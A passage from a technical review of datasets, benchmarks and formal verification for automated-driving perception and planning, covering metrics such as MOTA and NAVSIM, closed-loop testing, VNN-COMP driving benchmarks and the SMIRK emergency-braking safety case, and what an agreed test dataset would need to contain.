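A change of country can matter as much as a change of weather. Ladner and colleagues report that a small network trained on German traffic signs labelled 96.5% of German test signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though its developers had removed every class of sign that Germany doesn't have. The error rate was about five times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones. A dataset that covers one country's roads is therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform in another country.

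Each dataset is also tied to the sensors that recorded it. nuScenes was recorded by a car with six cameras, five radars and one lidar, so a manufacturer whose cameras are mounted elsewhere or produce sharper images can't use it to find out what its own car would have recorded. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, note that such benchmarks usually compare only the software, not the sensor hardware.

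Dataset licences are another obstacle. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of chip and car companies needed driving images for a speed test. A supplier might quote its test result in a bid to a carmaker, and nobody could be sure that a non-commercial licence allowed that, so the group decided to get explicit permission for every dataset it used. A company that submits results to an approval authority in order to sell cars would face at least the same doubt.

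### Scores that treat every mistake alike

These benchmarks are usually meant to rank programs. As Hoss and colleagues put it, a new program succeeds if it ranks above earlier ones, whether or not any of them is good enough for a car.

A common score for tracking road users, MOTA, shows the problem. It equals

1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / labelled objects

where an identity switch means that the program mistakes one road user for another between pictures, and an object counts again in every picture in which it appears. Suppose a test has 1,000 labelled objects in this sense and the program misses 50, with no other errors. Its score is 0.95. The misses could be 50 distant parked cars, each overlooked in a single picture. They could also be one child, overlooked for five seconds by a camera that takes ten pictures a second.

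The rule for what counts as a detection is also loose. At one of its thresholds, nuScenes accepts a detection if its centre is within 2 metres of the labelled centre. UN Regulation 157 requires an automated car to avoid a collision when another vehicle cuts in with a gap of 4.5 metres and a closing speed of 20 km/h. A 2-metre error would be nearly half that gap.

Some researchers have tried to score detection errors by their consequences instead. The planning KL-divergence metric compares what a motion planner would do given the detected objects with what it would do given the correct ones. An error that leaves the plan unchanged adds no penalty. Hoss and colleagues report that the nuScenes detection ranking would change significantly under this metric, and that the metric agreed better with people's judgement of which errors are dangerous. It's a better basis for a pass mark than MOTA, but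 the result depends on the planner, and a manufacturer's own planner may react differently to the same errors.

### How good are the labels?

Labels serve as the correct answers in these datasets, and people make them quickly and in large numbers. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, interviewed 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry, including three vehicle manufacturers and an annotation company. One interviewee worried less about boxes that were two pixels off than about inconsistent classes. Hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same instructions differently, so the same type of object could get one class in one picture and a different class in the next.

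The companies had no agreed measure of label quality. They had not settled whether annotators should guess when they couldn't identify something or mark it as unclear. The companies also couldn't measure variety. One interviewee asked how to tell whether a dataset contained enough variety of children, as well as enough children.

These interviews describe companies' own data and give no error rates, but checks of public data have found many errors. In 2020 Roboflow, a company that sells image-labelling software, checked 15,000 images in a dataset from the online school Udacity and found problems in 4,986, including unlabelled pedestrians and cars. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) found that more than 70% of the validation scenes in the ride-hailing company Lyft's driving dataset lacked at least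 one box. Neither figure applies to the five sets in the table, but both datasets were widely used before anyone published the errors.

Missing labels add noise to a detector's score and also penalize correct detections. If the annotator overlooked a pedestrian and the program found her, the program loses points for a false detection. As a detector improves, labeling errors will account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes.

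### Sets built around hazards

Ordinary driving contains few surprises, so some researchers collect them separately. *WildDash – Creating Hazard-Aware Benchmarks* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) introduced WildDash, a set of pictures from dashcam videos around the world. Each picture is marked with its visual hazards, such as blur, glare, reflections on the windscreen or a dirty lens, and the results show how far a program's score falls when a hazard is present. Some pictures are deliberately unusable, and the right response to them is to give no answer. The second version of WildDash has 4,256 public pictures and 776 with secret labels.

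WildDash's results by hazard are closer to what an approval authority needs than a single average, because the hazards match the kind of triggering condition that developers look for under ISO 21448. But each picture is a single frame from an unknown camera, so WildDash can't show how long a failure lasts or how far away the missed object was.

CODA is a collection of unusual obstacles. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) selected 1,500 scenes from KITTI, nuScenes and a Chinese dataset called ONCE, with about four unusual objects in each, from more than 30 categories. Detectors trained on large driving datasets reached at most 12.8% mean average recall, which measures the share of labelled objects that a detector finds. The selection process set aside ordinary objects that existing detectors already recognised, so, as with the robustness benchmarks whose proposers removed the easy pictures, a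 low score doesn't estimate how often a car would miss something on the road.

PeSOTIF (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) is named after the "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448. Its approximately 1,100 pictures of difficult weather, light and objects are enough to illustrate the standard's categories but too few to measure performance in each.

Waymo published a larger set of rare events in 2025. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that each make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. People rated several possible paths for the car in each situation, and a program scores well if its path is close to one they liked, so there can be more than one good answer. The benchmark does not set a minimum rating that a car should reach before it is allowed to drive.

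### Whether the car would have crashed

Recordings can't react to the car under test, so researchers who use them to test driving decisions often measure how far the program's planned path is from the one the human driver took. This is called an open-loop test, and it can be badly misleading.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed how poorly open-loop evaluation on nuScenes measures driving ability. Zhai, Feng and colleagues trained a simple network that received the car's recent movements and a basic command such as "turn left", but no camera or lidar data. Its average distance from the human path was about 20% smaller than that of methods that used such data. Most nuScenes scenes involve driving more or less straight on, which a program can predict quite well without any view of the road.

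A closed-loop benchmark simulates what happens next. For nuPlan, the company Motional collected about 1,200 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The planner receives the positions of other road users, and the simulator moves the car as the planner directs. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds of score, each out of 100:

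| Planner | Open loop: closeness to the human path | Closed loop: simulated driving among reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver's path | 100 | 80 |
| PDM-Open, a learned planner | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, a planner based on rules | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for following a car | 38 | 77 |

Excluding the replay of the human's recorded path, the planner whose path was closest to the human's scored lowest in the simulation. The replay itself lost points because it doesn't adjust when the simulated cars behave differently from the real ones.

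PDM-Closed's score of 92 also needs careful interpretation, because the planner scores several possible paths with criteria much like the benchmark's own. This is a sensible way to drive, but it means that the planner optimises for the test. nuPlan gives the planner the positions of other road users, so the score doesn't measure whether the car could have seen them.

Bench2Drive (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead supplies camera pictures, from the simulator CARLA. It has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 kinds of situation, and a run succeeds only if the car arrives in time without breaking a traffic rule. The blindfolded network completed none of the routes. UniAD, a well-known network that plans a path from camera pictures, completed 36. Another network, TCP, completed 66, even though its planned paths were on average 1.7 metres from the reference driver's, compared with 0.73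 metres for UniAD. TCP had the advantage of learning from an expert program with access to the simulator's exact data, so the comparison isn't a clean test of open-loop scoring, but it agrees with the nuPlan results.

Those scores are from 2024, and later systems do far better. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports success on about two thirds of the routes. But developers know all 220 routes in advance, so some of the progress may come from familiarity with the test.

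NAVSIM is a compromise between recordings and simulation. It takes real camera pictures, asks the program for a four-second plan, and computes where the car would go while everyone else moves as recorded. An at-fault collision with another road user or a departure from the drivable area reduces the score for that scene to zero. Otherwise the score is

(5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

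where each term lies between 0 and 1. A car that never moves but meets the other two criteria gets 7/12, or 58%. The larger problem for approval is the averaging. A program with nine perfect scenes and one collision scores 90%, and an authority would be much more interested in the collision.

The developers later added artificial views from nearby positions to test whether a program can recover from a small deviation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared the new scores with full closed-loop simulation and found an R² of 0.8, against 0.7 for the best earlier open-loop method. The new test, which takes less computation than full simulation, thus accounts for about 80% of the variation between planners in the simulated results. That is good enough for research, where a wrong ranking wastes some time. A manufacturer would still need the closed-loop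 test and evidence that its simulator is realistic. Hoss and colleagues consider real-world perception tests indispensable because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

### Scenario databases

A scenario database stores descriptions of events, such as a cut-in at a certain speed and distance in rain, instead of recordings. Testers recreate the events with the applicant's own vehicle, so the system doesn't have to process data from unfamiliar sensors.

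The University of Warwick and the data company Deepen AI opened the Safety Pool database in 2021 with more than 250,000 scenarios. Users can search it by operating conditions, so a shuttle company could select scenarios on town streets and exclude those on motorways. The database comes closer than any recorded dataset to specifying a driving function and its operating domain.

The total number of scenarios is less informative than it looks, because it is very easy to create more by changing parameters. One cut-in with ten speeds, ten gaps and ten rates of sideways movement gives 1,000 scenarios. Coverage of the situations that cause crashes is what matters, and the total doesn't measure it.

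Several organisations in Europe hold scenario databases in different formats. SUNRISE, a research project funded by the European Union from 2022 to 2025, developed a common way to search them, choose test cases and use the results in a safety argument. This is useful to an authority, which could otherwise get a different selection of tests from each database, but it doesn't produce one agreed set of tests that every applicant has to pass.

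A scenario also needs a pass criterion, which its description may not include. A tester could take the formula for the motorway cut-in from Regulation 157, but someone has to decide how much room the car should leave for a cyclist who wobbles at a junction.

### An industry benchmark for computers

MLPerf Automotive shows that the motor industry can agree on a benchmark. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs speed tests for machine learning, developed it with chip designers, software suppliers and carmakers. Shojaei and colleagues see strong signs that carmakers are already including it in their requests for quotations. But it measures hardware performance, meaning how quickly a computer can run a given network without spoiling its accuracy.

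Version 1.0 has five tasks. Two use single high-resolution images, one to detect objects and the other to label every pixel. A third locates objects in three dimensions from six cameras, a fourth runs UniAD, and the last runs a language model for the dashboard assistant. In the main division, entrants may not retrain the networks, but they may reduce numerical precision to save time, as long as the network keeps 99% or 99.9% of its original accuracy on the driving tasks.

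The score is the 99.9th percentile of response time, so 999 of every 1,000 responses are at least that fast. This is a strict standard for a speed test, and a valid run takes about a day. However, a camera that takes 15 pictures a second produces 1,000 pictures in 67 seconds, so about one response a minute could be slower and still be within the rules.

Shojaei and colleagues report processing times on the Nvidia V100, an older server processor. The last column below gives the distance a car travels at 50 km/h in that time.

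| Task | Network | Time at the 99.9th percentile | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in 3D, six cameras | BEVFormer-tiny | 100 ms | 1.4 m |
| Objects in one 8-megapixel picture | SSD | 592 ms | 8.2 m |
| Label for every pixel, one 8-megapixel picture | DeepLabv3+ | 1,728 ms | 24.0 m |
| Camera pictures to planned path | UniAD | 614 ms | 8.5 m |

Speed matters for safety because a car that travels 24 metres before it recognises a child may not stop in time. But a fast answer can be wrong, and the benchmark limits only how much accuracy a network loses on the new hardware. The best version of SSD that the developers trained reached a mean average precision of 0.714 out of a possible 1. They stopped there because a speed test only needs a network that is typical of what carmakers install. A chip could also rank first at running UniAD, even though a version of UniAD completed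 only 36 of Bench2Drive's 220 routes.

The developers wanted 8-megapixel pictures, which most public datasets don't have, so they obtained computer-generated scenes from the simulation company Cognata. They then checked whether using artificial pictures would distort the results. SSD took 73 to 76 milliseconds on average on real pictures from the Zenseact set, and 76 to 78 on the artificial ones. Running time depends on the number of pixels and hardly at all on what they show. A safety test would need to check whether the network makes the same mistakes on artificial pedestrians as on real ones, which can't be determined from similar running times.

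Shojaei and colleagues plan to add accuracy measures for difficult and rare objects, and for errors that cluster in time. These would bring the benchmark closer to measuring safety, but its limits would still need to be based on the errors a car can tolerate instead of on what the original network achieved.

### Driving networks in the verification competition

None of the datasets so far offers a proof about anything. Five benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 do concern driving, and Ladner and colleagues give these results for the best tool on each:

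| Benchmark | Instances | Proven | Falsified | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB YOLO | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| cGAN | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

The traffic-sign networks are the same ones used in the comparison of German, Belgian and Chinese signs. They are binarised, so most of their weights and signals can only be +1 or −1, which suits cheap, low-power hardware. The property is ordinary robustness, which requires the label to stay the same when any of the pixels change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. The benchmark has three pictures for each of three networks and uses all five sizes of change, which gives 45 instances.

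No tool proved any of them. Only α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT found counterexamples, and PyRAT found just one. Binarised networks are difficult for verifiers because their signals jump from −1 to +1 instead of rising gradually. Between jumps, a small change to the picture has no effect, so gradients give an attack little guidance. Linear bounds also fit the jumps poorly.

The benchmark shows that these networks are easy to fool, but it can't show how often a dirty or faded sign would fool them. At most nine of the 45 properties can be true, and the result looks alarming for a network that reads 96% of German signs correctly. But the whole benchmark depends on the choice of nine pictures, and a change of 15 in every pixel is much larger than a change of 1.

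YOLO is a family of networks that find objects in a picture in one pass. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the main part of the second version with a much smaller network. The resulting network takes a 52-by-52-pixel picture, divides it into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes five boxes for each cell, 845 in all. The property holds if, however the pixels change within the limit, the network still assigns the right object to at least one box with enough confidence.

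α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances, vibecheck and NeuralSAT 64 each, and PyRAT 50. Nobody found a counterexample, so the benchmark can't expose a false proof. The property is also generous. As its proposers describe it, the network may invent any number of other objects, and a car that brakes for imaginary pedestrians is dangerous too. Anyone using the benchmark should take the input size from the network file, since Ladner and colleagues list 1 to 308 inputs in their overview while the picture has 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112.

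The other YOLO benchmark is named after a Chinese traffic-sign dataset, CCTSDB. Four tools settled all 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. The networks have about 100,000 parameters and only two inputs that vary. The competition report doesn't explain what those inputs represent, so readers can't tell from it whether the 28 violations matter for road safety.

The cGAN benchmark, from Stony Brook University, concerns estimating the distance to a vehicle ahead from a camera image. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces the image a camera would take of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to stay within a range slightly wider than the range of input distances. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 instances and falsified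 12.

This is the only one of the four vision benchmarks whose documented property is about a physical quantity. The property limits the estimate's error to a set number of metres, which an engineer can use. But the proof shows only that two networks trained together agree to within that limit. If the generator draws a vehicle too small for its distance and the second network has learned the same mistake, the property holds even though the estimate is wrong on a real road.

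Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The 2026 benchmark has one network and 50 instances. The table gives α,β-CROWN's answers; vibecheck and PyRAT each counted one more property as false, as the rule on near misses allows. The report has no description of these properties either. The benchmark's full name includes "non-linear", and it exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0, where a property can include products of variables. A rule about braking would need such products because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

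### How far these are from a car's perception system

The most obvious gap is input size. The YOLO benchmark's network takes 8,112 numbers as input. The version of UniAD in MLPerf Automotive takes six images of 800 by 450 pixels, or about 6.5 million numbers, roughly 800 times as many.

The small network's input has too few pixels to show a pedestrian 50 metres away, so a proof about the network can't cover that case. At that distance, a camera with a 60-degree field of view captures a scene about 58 metres wide. If the image is 52 pixels wide, each pixel covers 1.1 metres, and a pedestrian half a metre wide spans less than half a pixel. In an image 3,840 pixels wide, as in MLPerf, the same pedestrian spans about 33 pixels.

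A car's perception system also combines data from several sensors and tracks objects from one image to the next. All four vision benchmarks check one image at a time, so they can't reveal the sequences of errors that Salay and colleagues' method needs.

A benchmark that allows only small changes to each pixel leaves out fog and low sun, which change large parts of the picture by much more than a few brightness levels. The generator in the cGAN benchmark comes closer to covering such changes, but only for surroundings it learned to draw.

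Faster verifiers would help with only some of this. The time limits for YOLO average five minutes a picture. An hour of driving at 15 pictures a second produces 54,000 pictures, and checking each for the full five minutes would take one machine about half a year. A faster verifier would shorten that time, but the robustness results would still cover only small neighbourhoods around pictures of scenes the car has already passed.

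## What an agreed automotive test dataset would have to contain

ACAS Xu has five physical inputs and a table of correct answers. A network that processes images from a car's camera has no such table, and its inputs are pixel values. Even a small colour image of 752 by 480 pixels contains more than a million of them.

### Why bounds on pixels can't describe a pedestrian

In a picture with only two pixels, left and right, suppose an empty road has a brightness of 100 in both, and a pedestrian in dark clothes lowers one of them to 20. A pedestrian on the left gives (20, 100), and a pedestrian on the right gives (100, 20). A property that covers both pictures with one range per pixel must allow each pixel to vary from 20 to 100. Those ranges also include (100, 100), the empty road, so a network that satisfies "brake for everything in this set" must also brake when the road is empty.

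The same thing happens with a million pixels. A property can join several sets of ranges with "or", but it would need a separate set for every position, pose, coat and background, which would make it just a collection of examples. Developers have four ways around this problem.

| Approach | What varies | What a good result supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the planner on lists of objects | Distances and speeds | A proof for a whole range of traffic situations | Whether the camera saw the pedestrian |
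| Generate pictures from a few numbers | Distance, light and similar settings | A proof for every picture the generator can draw in that range | Anything it draws badly |
| Bound a named disturbance | The strength of haze, blur or glare | A proof around one recorded picture | Scenes that nobody recorded |
| Test samples alone | Nothing | A measured error rate | Inputs unlike the samples |

The planner usually receives a list of road users from the perception system. Hoss and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in such a list: errors in an object's state (such as a speed that is too low), in its class, and in whether it exists. Bounds work well for state errors, because the verifier can let the speed vary by the size of the error, but they don't help with a missed pedestrian, who isn't on the list.

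Verifying a detector against a named disturbance such as haze can take little computation. A simple model of haze replaces each pixel p with tp + (1 − t)g, where g is the haze's grey and t falls from 1 in clear air towards 0. For a recorded picture, p is fixed, so a developer can put this formula in front of the detector as an extra layer whose only input is t. The verifier then has to cover a range of values for one number, say t from 0.5 to 1, instead of for a million pixels. Real haze hides distant things more than near ones, so a more realistic model needs the distance of every pixel.

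Generated images work in the same way, but a proof about them applies to real scenes only to the extent that the images resemble those scenes. An agreed dataset would therefore have to test perception mainly with samples, and could use formal properties for the planner and for a few disturbances.

### The function and its limits

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, its data and a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, so it makes a good running example.

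SMIRK's radar looks for objects ahead. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the first network finds a pedestrian, the second accepts the image, and a few simple rules find nothing implausible, such as a flying pedestrian, the car brakes as hard as it can.

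SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. The limit on false detections is stricter because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system missed, but cannot counteract sudden full braking. SMIRK is allowed to miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7% of pictures, but to make false detections within 80 metres in only 0.1%.

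A 7% miss rate is tolerable only because a human driver is also watching the road. A driverless shuttle with the same camera would need a much lower limit, so the dataset has to specify whether there is a human driver before it can include a pass mark.

An agreed dataset also has to define "pedestrian". SMIRK covers people who are upright and excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road. *PCICF* (2025) repeats a warning from ISO 21448 about a skateboard that a detector ignores because it moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. The definition would have to specify whether skateboarders, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles count. Otherwise, two suppliers could report miss rates for different groups of people.

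The dataset would also have to describe operating conditions as attributes with values. The table compares SMIRK with a second worked example, from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), and lists what an agreed set for town driving could use.

| Attribute | SMIRK | Crossing detector | Possible values in an agreed set |
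|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Rural, one lane, clear markings | UK town road with a crossing | Road type, number of lanes, type of crossing |
| Car's speed | Up to 70 km/h | About 60 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10 |
| Light | Day, sun overhead | Day | Below 10 lux, 10 to 1,000, above 1,000, plus the sun's angle |
| Weather | Clear | Variable, including fog | Rain in millimetres per hour, visibility in metres |
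| Pedestrians | None or one, moving in a straight line below 15 km/h | Groups allowed, crossing only at the crossing | Number, height, posture, speed, direction |
| Things that hide pedestrians | None | Other cars, gates | Share of the body hidden, and by what |

SMIRK's conditions are deliberately easy. They exclude a child running out between parked cars, which is an obvious reason to want automatic braking in a town.

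### From a requirement to the right pictures

Gauerhof and colleagues require the vehicle as a whole to stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They then require the detector to find pedestrians from 50 metres away, which they say is the distance the car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h. At their braking rate of 20 km/h per second, the car would stop in 25 metres. They don't explain the difference, but the other 25 metres would give the car 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h to recognise the pedestrian and decide. A dataset should include this calculation, because the distance determines which pictures the dataset needs.

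One paper divides the requirements for the data into relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and checks JAAD, a public set of driving videos, against them.

| Quality | Requirement | What JAAD offers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings of the types found in the UK | Crossings in North America and Eastern Europe |
| Relevance | The kinds of people who use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but nobody with an umbrella and no people with disabilities |
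| Completeness | Enough variety of weather and light | Snow and rain, but no fog or sunset |
| Completeness | Pedestrians as far away as the car needs to see them | Mostly pedestrians very close to the car |
| Completeness | Effects of sensor faults, such as a scratched lens | None |
| Accuracy | Boxes that hold the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% too large | No account of how anyone checked the boxes |
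| Balance | Comparable numbers for each relevant group | No control over the numbers |

JAAD clearly met only two of the 14 data requirements, those on the camera's picture format and position. It was never meant for this purpose, but the result shows how much an applicant would have to add to a readily available public dataset.

Balance is harder to define than it looks in the table. Borg and colleagues cite Swedish figures in which men aged 20 or over are 39% of the population, 31% of the pedestrians in accidents and 57% of those killed. A dataset could match any of these shares. They started from the share of deaths, then added more women to avoid a bias, and ended up with 50% men. For a test set, it would be simpler to include enough pictures of every group to measure performance on each one properly, and to weight the results afterwards.

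Distance matters so much because people farther away look smaller in the image. Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD and measured how many pedestrians it missed, averaged over settings from strict to lenient.

| Pedestrian's height in the picture | Not hidden | 25% to 75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75 pixels | 46.8% | 54.1% | 62.2% |
| 75 to 100 pixels | 20.2% | 28.9% | 36.5% |
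| 100 to 200 pixels | 8.0% | 16.1% | 25.7% |
| 200 to 400 pixels | 7.5% | 13.2% | 19.1% |
| 400 to 600 pixels | 10.8% | 21.2% | 31.0% |

In SMIRK's camera, an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 30 pixels high at 50 metres and 19 at 80 metres, smaller than anyone in this table. Yet SMIRK's detector, without the anomaly detector, missed pedestrians in only 45 of 65,330 test pictures at those distances. The networks and the scoring differ, but most of the gap between these results and those in the table probably arises because SMIRK looks for one person in an empty green landscape. Simulated pictures this simple can show that a test procedure works, but they can't replace pictures of real streets.

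The value of tracing a requirement is that someone else can check every link. This is how one of SMIRK's runs from the vehicle to the pictures and back:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Trigger | The radar predicts a collision in less than 4 seconds |
| Distance | At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds |
| Detector | Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy |
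| Data requirement | Include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Data | Pedestrians start 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 metres ahead |
| Check | Plot the distances in the finished set |
| Result | 94.4% on the final test pictures |

The third step is a reconstruction, since Borg and colleagues don't derive the 80 metres, but it is consistent with their figure. By the same calculation, raising the speed limit to 90 km/h would extend the required range to 100 metres, the distance the car covers in four seconds. Beyond 80 metres, the complete system missed the simulated child in 24% of pictures, compared with 0.6% closer in. This difference can be measured only because the data extends past the range that SMIRK has to cover, and an agreed dataset should likewise extend past each of its limits.

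### What one record holds

These calculations require more than the label "pedestrian" and a box around the person. Here is an invented record for the town version of the emergency brake.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source | Picture 37 of 60, at 10 per second, test track, child-sized dummy |
| Camera | 1,920 × 1,200 pixels, focal length 1,800 pixels, 1.3 m above the road |
| Conditions | Town street, 20 lux, rain at 4 mm per hour |
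| Car | 40 km/h, driving straight ahead |
| Pedestrian | 1.2 m tall, upright, walking from the right at 1.5 m/s |
| Position | 32.0 m ahead (± 0.2 m), 4.0 m to the right (± 0.1 m), measured by lidar |
| Box | 68 pixels tall if fully visible (± 2 pixels) |
| Hidden | 40%, behind a parked van |
| Agreement | Three of three annotators chose "pedestrian" |
| Right answer | Brake, because they collide in 2.9 seconds if neither changes course |

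An authority can recompute the right answer from the other fields. The car reaches the dummy's position in 32.0 / 11.1 = 2.9 seconds. By then the dummy has walked 4.3 metres and stands 0.3 metres past the middle of the car's path. This calculation is the closest equivalent a camera dataset has to the ACAS Xu table.

The distance has to come from lidar or a surveyed track because annotators can't judge it accurately from a picture. With SMIRK's camera, an error of one pixel in the height of a person 50 metres away changes the estimated distance by about 1.7 metres, but both worked examples require positions to within 50 centimetres. The rule that a box may be at most 10% too large is also hard to meet by hand. A person half a metre wide is less than six pixels wide at 80 metres, so an annotator would have to place the edges to within about half a pixel. The dataset should therefore record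 the uncertainty of each label, so that testers can discount errors smaller than that uncertainty.

Using a simulator avoids this work, since the position of every object is already available. But a simulated scene contains only what somebody put there. Apart from the objects in the scripts, only the clouds vary in SMIRK's scenes.

### Scenarios and rare hazards

A scenario with adjustable parameters can cover a range of conditions evenly. For pedestrians crossing from one side, Borg and colleagues combined four walking speeds, seven angles and ten distances, which gives 280 scenarios. Adding pedestrians who cross from the other side or walk along the road brought the total to 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated people, or 4,928 in all. The car stood still in these scenarios, which were used to collect images.

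The tests with the moving car varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting side, distance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, which gives 2,430 combinations. Pairwise testing cut these to 25 by picking a small set of runs that includes every pair of values from any two parameters at least once. This method is based on the idea that most faults need only one or two conditions to appear.

Their 25 runs can't do this. Six appearances and five directions already make 30 pairs, and each run covers only one. In the published list, just one pedestrian moves straight towards the car. In that run, the pedestrian started 20 metres from the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and was still doing 15.99 when they collided. Borg and colleagues report that the car braked but barely slowed down, and they don't explain why about a second of full braking had so little effect. SMIRK avoided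 a collision in 23 of the 25 runs, but the missing pairs include other pairs with the direction in which it did worst.

An agreed dataset should come with a program that counts the pairs of conditions it covers, so that anyone can check the claimed coverage. It would also need to cover some combinations of three conditions, because night, rain and dark clothing may be dangerous only when all three occur together.

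Rare hazards should be in a separate part of the dataset, with results for each hazard, as in WildDash. That part could start with fog, low sun, umbrellas, wheelchairs, and dirty or scratched lenses, which are gaps in JAAD. It could also include pedestrians at the edge of the picture. According to Hoss and colleagues, UN Regulation 157 already calls for tests of small targets such as pedestrians near the edges of the sensors' required field of view. Only 1,031 of SMIRK's 208,884 final test pictures show a pedestrian touching the edge, and the complete system missed 22% of those.

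The set also needs things that look like pedestrians but aren't. Borg and colleagues list 20 data requirements, but their tracing table omits the one for pictures without pedestrians. Telling pedestrians from other objects turned out to be a weak point for SMIRK, whose detector had to see cylinders in training before it could distinguish simple shapes from people. SMIRK's only distractors are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, whereas a street has statues, posters of people and coats hanging on railings. For each of these, the set should record whether the car is expected to carry on.

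### Properties and reference networks

The planner's part of the set can follow the ACAS Xu pattern closely. Take a pedestrian standing in the road and a planning network with three inputs: the closing speed, the gap, and the pedestrian's sideways distance from the middle of the car's path. A car 1.8 metres wide will hit anyone standing within 0.9 metres of the middle. Since the detector's position may be wrong by 0.5 metres, the planner has to brake for any reported distance up to 1.4 metres. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after the version line, a violation could look like this:

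```
(declare-network planner
  (declare-input X float32 [3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 2.8))
(assert (<= X[0] 16.7))
(assert (>= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] (* 4.0 X[0])))
(assert (>= X[2] -1.4))
(assert (<= X[2] 1.4))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

X[0] is the closing speed in metres per second, X[1] the gap in metres and X[2] the sideways distance. The fourth condition limits the gap to the distance the car covers in four seconds. Y[0] is the score for braking and Y[1] the score for carrying on, so the last line describes a planner that does not score braking higher than carrying on.

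The extra 0.5 metres can cause needless braking, because somebody standing safely at 1.8 metres could appear to be at 1.3. A second property should therefore forbid braking for people well outside the path, say beyond 3 metres and not moving towards it. Together, the two properties limit how imprecise the detector can be. An ordinary program could apply a braking rule this simple without a neural network, so the properties would be more useful for a planner that has to consider many road users at once.

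The set should also include open reference networks in ONNX format, with at least one planner and one detector. Verifier developers could compare their tools on them, and a test laboratory could check its equipment by reproducing the published results. SMIRK's detector is a reasonable candidate because its weights are only 14 MB and its training data is public, but it would be hard for current verifiers because its input images are large.

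One of the reference detectors should contain a deliberate fault, for example a tendency to overlook people in yellow jackets. A laboratory whose tests missed the fault would know that its tests were too weak. Hidden counterexamples are used to check verifiers in the same way.

### Pass marks that reflect harm

Engineers who hadn't worked on SMIRK's detector ran the final test. The table shows the detector's results with and without the anomaly detector.

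| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last limit is stated inconsistently, which a standard would need to avoid. The requirement allows 1% of the five-picture runs to fail, but the table of results allows 3%. SMIRK's failure rate is 2.3%, so it meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

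SMIRK's misses also come in clusters, which show up only in sequences of pictures. The two networks together missed about 2% of the pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses were scattered at random, fewer than 0.4% of the five-picture sequences would contain two or more, but the actual share is about six times as high.

The anomaly detector brought false detections below the limit. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false detections but caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres of the car. The final test used three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. In the separate results for men, women and children, the construction worker accounts for 2,546 of the extra misses, or 92%, presumably because his clothes looked least like those in the training pictures.

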